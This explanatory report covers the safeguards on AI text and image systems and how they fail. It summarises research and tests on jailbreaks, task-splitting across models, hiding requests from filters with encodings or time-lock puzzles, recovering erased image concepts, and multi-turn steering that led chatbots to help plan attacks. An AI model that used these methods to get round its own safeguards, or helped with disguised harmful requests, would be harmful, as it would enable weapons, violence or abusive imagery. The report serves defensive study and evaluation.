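A low average rate of false positives would not have protected those researchers. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and one of Cunningham and colleagues' smaller classifiers flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their larger ones did. A filter can wrongly block one request in a thousand overall and still block a virologist several times a day. Changing the threshold cannot do much for her, because her questions resemble an attacker's. Verifying who she is can help more, and Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life scientists looser biology safeguards. Such a programme would help most in an outbreak if the people responding had enrolled beforehand.

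### Harm spread across harmless answers

Filters check individual texts, but the harm may come from how a user combines them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) demonstrated this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They gave the difficult but harmless parts of a harmful task to a strong, well-protected model, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model with poor safeguards. When they tried to produce software with deliberate security flaws, a combination of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 3%. The strong model's answers could all be harmless, in which case even a perfect filter would not block them.

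Splitting a task well often takes expertise that the most worrying novices lack, since a person who doesn't understand a process doesn't know which questions to ask or how to fit the answers together. But Jones and colleagues also had the weaker model do the splitting automatically, with some success. The need for expertise is therefore a temporary protection at best, because freely available models keep improving.

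In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research, and noted that a single biology request can look legitimate and still serve a dangerous larger project, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A firm can respond by looking at whole conversations and accounts, but this helps only if it can see enough of the project. A user who divides the work among several companies' models shows each company only a fragment, and no company can inspect what someone does with a downloaded model at home.

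In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) define a mathematical measure of how much an answer helps someone infer forbidden knowledge, even if the answer contains none of it. An answer that rules out half the possible solutions to a dangerous problem leaks information by this measure, and small leaks can add up over many questions. The researchers prove that a defence which limits the leakage must also make the model less useful for some legitimate purposes.

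The theorem does not establish how large that loss must be. If the harmless pieces are already in textbooks, blocking them harms honest users a lot and hinders attackers very little, so a sensible firm would let them through. Its best chance is to find the few steps that are both essential to the harm and hard to learn elsewhere, and focus its filters on them. Some harmful projects have such steps, but a fraudster who needs only a polite letter and a list of common bank procedures can get both through ordinary requests.

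### Two proofs about filters

Even when all the harm is in one text, no filter can recognise it every time, as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship*. The argument is clearest for computer programs, which chat models often write. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program would ever erase a disk. For any program Q that leaves the disk alone, we could write a new program that runs Q and then erases the disk. The new program erases the disk only if Q finishes, so the filter's verdict would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every such program, so the perfect filter cannot exist.

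They extend the argument from programs to ordinary language. A model that follows instructions can write its answer in a code that the user can reverse. A filter without the key may be unable to tell a harmful answer in that code from a harmless one.

These results concern a filter that must be right about every possible text, including programs of unlimited length. A firm doesn't need such a filter. It can tolerate some errors, limit the length of answers and block whatever its filter can't interpret, although it couldn't sell a coding assistant if it blocked every program it couldn't fully analyse. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved a similar result about computer viruses, and antivirus software has been useful ever since. The results about filters are a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises complete protection, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real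 filter will fail.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that have less computing power than the model they guard, and does not require them to be perfect. Firms usually want such filters because a check that used as much computing power as the answer would roughly double the cost of the service.

Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, no efficient filter can do meaningfully better than guess which prompts are harmful. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. Adding computers doesn't speed it up, because each step needs the result of the one before. If opening the message takes more computation than the filter can do but less than the model can, the model can read a request that the filter can't distinguish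 from random characters in an innocent prompt. Ball and colleagues also prove a related result for filters that check answers.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved.
- The filter has substantially less computing power than the model.
- The model will actually open the message and act on what it finds.

The third assumption is the most doubtful for commercial products. The proof shows that vulnerable models exist, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one. A chat model may make a mistake in a long calculation, and its safety training may make it refuse once it has read the request. A firm could also reject prompts containing long strings of random-looking characters, though this would block some legitimate prompts that include technical data. However, the second assumption describes ordinary commercial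 practice, and models are getting better at long calculations, so the result may become more relevant.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model that only read text cannot guarantee safety. Their result does not rule out a filter that monitors the model's internal activity, as OpenAI's does for Astra. When the model decodes a hidden message, some trace of the request should appear in that activity, though nobody has proved that a classifier that uses little compute can always find it.

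### Defences against attackers who adapt

How well a filter works depends on who is testing it. Many researchers have measured defences against a fixed collection of old attacks, but an adaptive attacker watches how a safeguard responds and changes approach. A filter that blocks 95% of a fixed collection may do much worse against this attacker, who will look for more requests like the 5% that got through.

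In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used automated searches and human attackers who adapted to each defence, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers were skilled and had ample computing power, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary user would succeed. But the gap is large enough that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that a defence will hold up.

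### What good filters achieve

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have faced adaptive attackers for longer than most published defences. In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They had to find one method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful report and told participants how the system was built. It also told them which of the answers they obtained had passed, something an attacker without expertise would struggle to judge.

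The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. When the researchers required detail similar to that model's, no report answered more than five. Many of the highest-scoring reports were also less dangerous than their scores suggested. Some participants had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others had obtained very long answers that happened to mention enough items on the marking sheet.

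In one reported attack, the classifier flagged the answers, but a programming mistake let up to 128 more tokens reach the user afterwards, so the attack at first looked like a complete bypass of the system. Firms therefore have to test both the filter and the software that carries out its decisions.

The prototype was not fit for sale, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers then built a more lenient version focused on chemical weapons and tested it on attacks using disguises absent from its training. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks from 86% to under 5%. The new version required 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations, which would be 38,000 a day for a service handling 10 million. The researchers measured this refusal rate on only 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, so the true rate could be somewhat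 higher or lower.

Anthropic's two results come from different versions of its system, so they don't show that either version was both usable and resistant to human attackers. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused nearly half its traffic. The usable version had faced only automated tests, with no human attacker adapting to it.

In February 2025, Anthropic publicly invited anyone to try to get a Claude model protected by filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The filters made success rare and slow, but one person with a working method could have shared it with everyone else.

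The 2026 successor was a response to such failures. The original answer classifier did not read the user's question, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only when read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with one that evaluates the whole exchange. They then reduced the computing it needed, first by adding a quick preliminary check and later by using a linear probe for that check. A linear probe is a simple formula that computes a score from the internal activity the model produces anyway while it writes. They estimate that, on one open-weight model, such a probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computing per token than a small separate classifier.

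The researchers invited people to attack each version. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The computing column shows each version's computing use relative to the older design, which is set at 100.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
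|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Quick check, then full check | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The older design added roughly a quarter to the cost of running the model in 2025, while the final system adds less than 1%. The final system also refuses far fewer requests than the 0.38% reported a year earlier.

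The evidence for greater security is good but weaker than the table suggests. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks, so finding only one could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight high-risk attacks in almost a million attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. Even this comparison is approximate, because the questions and payments changed between rounds.

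Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the paid programme found one for its immediate predecessor either, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. When paid participants find no universal jailbreak, that shows the filter resists people with their skill and patience, but a more determined group may still get through.

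Disguising a request to get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises that had worked against the older design on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under the other. A novice who cannot tell which parts of the instructions are wrong gains much less than the successful bypass suggests. But the researchers expect attackers to find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

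The very low refusal rates come from filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that check for a narrow set of weapons questions. Fable 5 is a far more capable model. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, but still blocked more innocent requests than at any earlier release. On June 30, 2026, the day before the model returned, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it. By Anthropic's account, the US government's AI testing centre agreed that the model's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

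## Why are image generators and editors hard to protect?

The text filters that have held up best look for a narrow set of weapons questions, where the harm lies in particular technical facts. The harm from an image depends instead on how it looks and who is in it. A firm can remove material from the training data, alter the trained model, check the prompt or check the finished picture, but forbidden images get past all four safeguards. If the service also edits users' photographs, the firm can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed to the edit.

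### Removing pictures from the training data

Image models learn from captioned pictures, and deleting forbidden pictures before training may not stop a model from generating similar ones, because it can combine things it learned separately. For example, a model that has seen astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse without ever having seen one. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two, and so could produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even if its training data contained none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

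Creţu and colleagues tested how much this would help. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned images, and the best found 94%. Missing the other 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in the datasets of billions of images that developers commonly use. They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results.

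If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With the filtered models, the researchers needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, so more than one picture in five showed what they wanted. The children in those pictures did look seven or eight years older than in the unfiltered models' pictures. Filtering also had side effects, as one filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and the prompts "woman" and "mother" became less likely to produce young women.

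A firm can remove more from its training data, but this makes the model less useful. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed all people from its training data. The developers could not get it to produce a picture of a person, harmful or otherwise, and few customers would want such a product. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, a model that anyone can download, removed less. They left out images that scored high for sexual content, but other researchers later got the model to produce explicit pictures.

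Even perfect filtering protects only a model that outsiders cannot retrain. To simulate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues used a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of it, 87 of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that current child filters give limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to models that people can download. The experiments used much smaller datasets than commercial developers do, but this gives little reason to expect filters to work better for those developers, because the filtered concept was easier to recover from the model trained on the larger dataset.

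### Erasing a concept from the model

Retraining a large model every time someone finds a new problem would be very expensive. Researchers have therefore tried concept erasure, which alters a finished model so that it no longer draws a chosen thing. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published an influential method in 2023. It exploits the way a diffusion model follows a prompt. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture both with and without the prompt, and the difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. Gandikota's method retrains the model so that naming the concept c pulls the picture the other way:

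new prediction for c = ε(xₜ) − η[ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)]

Here xₜ is the noisy picture at step t, ε is the original model's prediction, and η sets how strongly the new model steers away from the concept.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested this method and six others in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). An image classifier recognised the objects in the original model's images of ten kinds of object 77.9% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time after Gandikota's erasure. Pham and colleagues then searched mathematically for an artificial input to replace the erased word, without changing the model, and recognition rose to 60.1%. None of the seven methods had fully removed the concepts it was meant to erase.

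Most of the knowledge was probably in the erased models already, rather than added by the search. When Pham and colleagues tried the search on concepts that a model had barely seen in training, it worked much worse. The search requires a copy of the model, however, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) divide erasure methods into those that steer a model away from a concept and those that make the concept itself less likely. Of the four methods in the table, the first two mainly steer, while the other two do more to make the concept itself less likely. STEREO alternates between searching for attacks and erasing whatever they recover, and gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept improbable. Each figure is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept.

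| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, searched-for input | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| Gandikota's method (one variant) | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all four methods appear to work. The two that also withstood the search did much more damage to everything else the model could draw. That damage is especially a problem when the erased concept is close to something customers want. According to *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), erasing "nudity" also makes pictures of a "woman" or a "person" worse.

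An erased concept can also return when a model starts from a partly generated picture. Lu and colleagues ran the first 10 of 50 steps on the original model, then had models with the concept erased finish the picture. The classifier recognised the concept in 62.1% of the pictures that Unified Concept Editing's model completed and in 21.2% of those that STEREO's completed, although STEREO had resisted the search for inputs. An editor always starts from a picture, so a firm that tests erasure only with words may badly overestimate how well it will work in an editor, though a user's photograph is a different starting point from a picture the original model has partly generated.

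Newer methods build in resistance to known attacks, but *VisualErase* (2026) describes how attacks have also moved on, from searching for words to using pictures without text. In the latest audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues recorded how the original model's internal activity changed when a prompt named a concept, then added part of that pattern to the erased model's activity. For nudity, an automatic detector found the concept in 48% to 77% of the resulting pictures, depending on which of five erasure methods was used. When they added random patterns of the same size instead, the detector found it in at most 6%. Most objects also came back, and Seurat's style often did, but Pikachu seldom returned and Monet's style never did.

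This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears, because the pattern came from the original model and may have supplied some of what the erased model lacked. Still, erasure is at best one layer of protection, and a firm that relied on it alone to block nudity would be taking a large risk.

### Innocent words and forbidden pictures

Checking the prompt can stop a request before the service uses any computing power to generate an image. But a short prompt doesn't specify most of the picture. The model fills in details such as the pose, clothing, expression and background, which a prompt check can't examine because they haven't been generated yet.

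In June 2026 the British security firm Mindgard said it had obtained violent and sexualised images from ChatGPT with an innocuous-looking request. The BBC reported the story first. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account, *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), some of the images showed severe injuries or hinted at sexual crimes. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, a computer scientist at Lancaster University, was especially concerned that the request had not asked for such content. Under the definition used so far, a user who sent the request by accident would not have circumvented a safeguard.

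Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and had apparently received no reply by June 22, according to the security company Malwarebytes. In a statement to the BBC, which GMX's *ChatGPT can generate sexualised and violent images* carried in English, OpenAI said it had added safeguards "after investigating this trend" and that it combines automatic moderation with human review. Mindgard then reported that it could get past the new protections with small changes to the request, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

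This suggests that OpenAI had blocked certain wordings without fixing whatever led the model from an innocent request to a violent picture. The wording explains only part of the failure, because OpenAI also checks finished pictures. A prompt's wording doesn't change what the picture shows, so this second check must have missed the images too.

None of these accounts gives a success rate, so it is unclear how often the request worked. Mindgard also makes money by finding such weaknesses. In July it told Axios that the same request worked on Grok, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

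Other evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond one request. In January, Mindgard told OpenAI about a different way to get sexualised pictures of invented and real people, which it disclosed in February in *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). In October, *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reported that researchers had got past the nudity filters of OpenAI and Google, and that newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones.

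### What the picture checker looks for

A check on the finished picture doesn't depend on the user's words, but it finds only what its builders designed it to find. One example is the safety filter in the first version of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022. The developers did not document the filter, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out what it did from the code (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

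The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, or vectors. CLIP's training gives a picture and a fitting caption vectors that point in similar directions. The filter compared the finished picture's vector u with the vectors v of 17 forbidden concepts, using the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The filter blacked out any picture whose similarity to a concept exceeded that concept's threshold. The developers had published the concepts' vectors but not the words they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 concerned sex or nudity. The filter therefore let through graphic violence, including violence against children. Three extra concepts covered depictions of children, but they only made the filter stricter about the 17 sexual ones.

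The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz. CLIP had apparently placed pictures of Trump close to the sexual concepts by accident, and no choice of threshold would neatly fix that.

Today's checkers can apply a much broader policy. OpenAI has checked both text and images since it launched image generation in GPT-4o, and its current image checker is a model trained to reason about written rules. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) reports how the checks performed on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In thinking mode, Images 2.0 reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

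| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden pictures the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Forbidden pictures the picture check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Forbidden pictures at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures, because OpenAI had trained it to turn requests for them into safe ones. But the checks missed a larger share of the ones it did produce, and the prompt check missed more than half. This is probably because the obvious requests had already ended in harmless pictures, leaving the subtler ones. In both modes, the user would have seen a forbidden picture in a little under 1% of all attempts. OpenAI's later test of Images 2.5 had a similar result.

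Using two checks helps a good deal. In standard mode, 3.9% of the forbidden pictures got past both checks, and in thinking mode 12.5% did. If the checks' mistakes were unrelated, those figures would have been 2.9% and 12.0%, so the checks had only a few weaknesses in common.

These results probably overstate the system's safety somewhat. An automatic grader classified the pictures, so any forbidden picture it missed counted as safe. OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas an adaptive attacker would have built on the 27 successes.

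Safeguards have to look for more kinds of harmful content as image models improve. OpenAI's Images 2.0 can draw dense, accurate text, so it could give someone dangerous instructions as an infographic. A bioweapons expert who reviewed test pictures found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI responded by writing a biological safety policy for images and applying it to everything users upload and everything the model draws.

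### Consent is not in the pixels

An adult performer might ask an image editor for a nude version of her own publicity photograph, while a man might ask for the same edit to a photograph of his colleague. The first request may be lawful. The second would produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The two results could look equally realistic and explicit, so even a flawless checker that examined only the pictures could not tell which one was abusive.

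The service usually doesn't know who is in a photograph or whether that person uploaded it. It might recognise a celebrity's face, but most people are not celebrities, and even a name wouldn't show what the person had agreed to. Age is also hard to judge. US law defines CSAM by whether the person is under 18, but many 17-year-olds look older than many 19-year-olds, so an age estimate that is good on average can still be wrong about a particular person.

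Some firms refuse by default. Early in 2026, Reuters asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama for edits it had tried on Grok. All three declined, and ChatGPT cited a concern about editing "someone's image without their consent". ChatGPT could not check whether the person had consented, so refusing was the safer guess.

The Guardian found such refusals less dependable in October. It asked chatbots to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini first refused, saying it could not alter a real person's appearance without their consent, but made the change when the Guardian reworded the request. The picture was AI-generated, so Gemini's reason for refusing didn't apply, but it would presumably have made the change just as easily if the woman had been real.

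The same services refused some requests to remove a dress, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). A checker built to find nudity is not designed to flag a woman's hair, but an edit that exposes it can be a serious violation for a woman who covers her hair in public. The Guardian ran its tests after a French member of parliament posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. The newspaper could not establish what software, if any, he had used.

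### Three possible rules

A service can't tell whether the person shown in a picture has consented, so it needs a rule that doesn't depend on consent. The broadest option is to ban pictures of real people. OpenAI had such a rule for realistic pictures in 2022, as Rando and colleagues note, while Stable Diffusion had no such limit. The rule protects against political and sexual fakes, but it also prevents people from making satire, restoring a photograph of a grandparent or touching up their own portrait, which is much of what people want an editor for. The service must also still distinguish real people from invented ones, which Gemini failed to do.

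A narrower rule would forbid revealing edits to any uploaded photograph of a person. Its great advantage is that the firm wouldn't need to know who the person is, whether they are real or what they agreed to. The rule would also restrict a fairly small group of legitimate users, such as swimwear retailers, medical illustrators and artists who work with consenting models. The firm would have to define "revealing", and the hijab tests are a good reason to include the removal of religious dress. The rule wouldn't cover images made without an upload, and a user may be able to get a picture of a well-known person just by typing the name.

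The third possibility is to require proof of consent. The person in the photograph might confirm their identity with a live picture and approve the specific edit. This would let the retailer and the artist carry on, but it would not work for group photographs, dead relatives, or politicians who don't want to be caricatured. The firm would also have to collect identity documents or face scans from people who may not be its customers. Some users would forge the proof, and others would pressure a partner into giving it.

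The second rule looks like the best default for a general-purpose editor, with exceptions for businesses that can prove consent. A retailer who is wrongly refused can apply for access or use other software, but nobody can reliably recall an abusive picture once it has spread. The firm should apply the rule to the finished picture as well as the request, since an innocent request can produce a revealing result. No exception can cover children, because their consent would not make a sexual image lawful. The service should therefore also refuse whenever it is unsure that the person is an adult.

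## How much effort does it take to get past current safeguards?

Every safeguard fails some of the time, so an attacker's chance of getting past one depends partly on how many times they can try. As with the filtered image models described earlier, if each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 0.1% chance per try becomes about 63% after 1,000 tries. When p is small, an attacker needs roughly 0.7/p tries for a 50% chance of success and 3/p for a 95% chance. Cutting p to a tenth therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand, but less of one for someone running a program. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that when a chatbot refused testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that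 tests AI models, they turned to a custom algorithm.

### What bans change

The formula lets the attacker go on for ever, but a firm can close the account. Suppose each failed try leads to a ban with probability b. Each try then ends in success, in a ban, or in neither, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance that success comes before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

With p at 0.1%, some invented values of b give these results:

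| Chance of a ban after each failed try | Chance of success before the ban | Accounts needed for better than even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 70 |

A patient attacker would eventually succeed with a single account if the firm never banned it. Bans force the attacker to use many accounts, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. Setting up seventy free accounts is a nuisance if each requires only an email address, but much harder if each requires an identity check. The firm also has to ban users quickly, because closing an account doesn't take back an answer that the user has already copied.

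Real tries are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the firm. If an average of 0.1% means that one forbidden request in a thousand always gets through and the rest never do, resubmitting a refused request achieves nothing. But an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal what to change, so later tries are more likely to succeed. A firm that monitors its traffic can block a method once it recognises it, which lowers p for everyone who tries that method afterwards.

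### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. GAO released the results in November. All four platforms' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past all four with common techniques, and each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO judged feasible.

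The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about the electrical grid, and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO did not disclose which platform produced which result. The tests therefore can't show which of the four is safest, or how any of them would have handled the other scenario. But the investigators' success on all four is still informative, because it would happen only about 6% of the time if they had an even chance on each.

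The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. The investigators succeeded after improvising follow-ups based on each system's answers. They started with free accounts and later paid for three ordinary subscriptions for higher usage limits. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours, but they got past each platform's safeguards in less than half that time.

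The failure of the prewritten prompts is the most encouraging result for the firms, because it suggests that copying a prompt from a published collection often no longer works. But improvising a follow-up takes more persistence than technical skill. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Bans did little to stop the investigators. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account, but only after testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A late suspension can still prevent a second attempt or alert someone to the first, but these investigators already had their plans.

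According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. Even at this low rate, the chance of at least one failure in 325 responses would be about 95% if each response failed independently. The responses were not really independent, since each depended on the conversation before it. OpenAI also graded the answers one at a time, whereas GAO judged them as a whole.

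GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It found mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place, according to the Associated Press report *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). The investigators did not carry out the plans and could not verify every step. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours, when this would otherwise take weeks or months. Saving that much time could matter a great deal to an attacker, but GAO judged the saving without measuring it, because its four tests included no comparison group working with a search engine.

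Mascaro reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. They may well have, but only repeating the tests could show whether the same investigators would now need longer to get past them.

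### When testers mostly just asked

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN published a test in which safeguards often failed without such persistence. In November and December 2025, researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios of planned violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They analysed 720 responses. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI usually refused, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

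According to CCDH's own summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, the testers first made their violent intentions apparent and then asked about targets and weapons. Because they mostly did not disguise what they wanted, the results are better evidence of missing or weak refusals than of circumvention. Many questions about a public place are harmless on their own, so a chatbot had to connect the question with what the user had said earlier.

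CCDH concludes that safeguards exist and that most companies are choosing not to use them. The first claim is well supported, because two chatbots usually refused the same requests. The test can't show why the other eight didn't. Their makers may have decided against stricter safeguards, or may have believed their existing ones worked.

Researchers at Cisco, the networking and security company, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with requests about biological weapons, and their attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, according to The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal. They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

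The formula for repeated attempts supports Chang, even for the model with the lowest rate. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. But the 8% could also mean that 8% of the forbidden requests worked and the rest never would, in which case repetition would help much less. The rates also don't measure how accurate or useful the answers were.

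### Expert hours and attackers' dollars

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort more directly, by recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. Some disguises make a model less accurate, but these jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

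AISI compared how long an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. One took 10 minutes because of a publicly known weakness, while the other took more than 7 hours and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, though copying a finished one would still be quick.

A model's safeguards can also be much stronger on one subject than on another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, an AISI researcher describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Some forbidden requests need no jailbreak because the model answers them anyway. A company's claims about its biological safeguards may therefore be true even if its model has little protection against fraud.

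AISI's most recent published time comes from its spring 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final result because the version it received had a configuration problem. Six hours is still less than a working day, but it is much longer than the ten minutes that some subjects took in 2025, which may mean that cybersecurity safeguards have improved.

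More capable models do not automatically resist attacks better. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money companies put into them. The wide range that Cisco found is consistent with this, but Cisco's figures alone can't establish the cause.

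Hours of human work may become a less useful measure of effort as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, an attacker mainly pays for computing and access. The research organisation FAR.AI measures effort in money instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Getting past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

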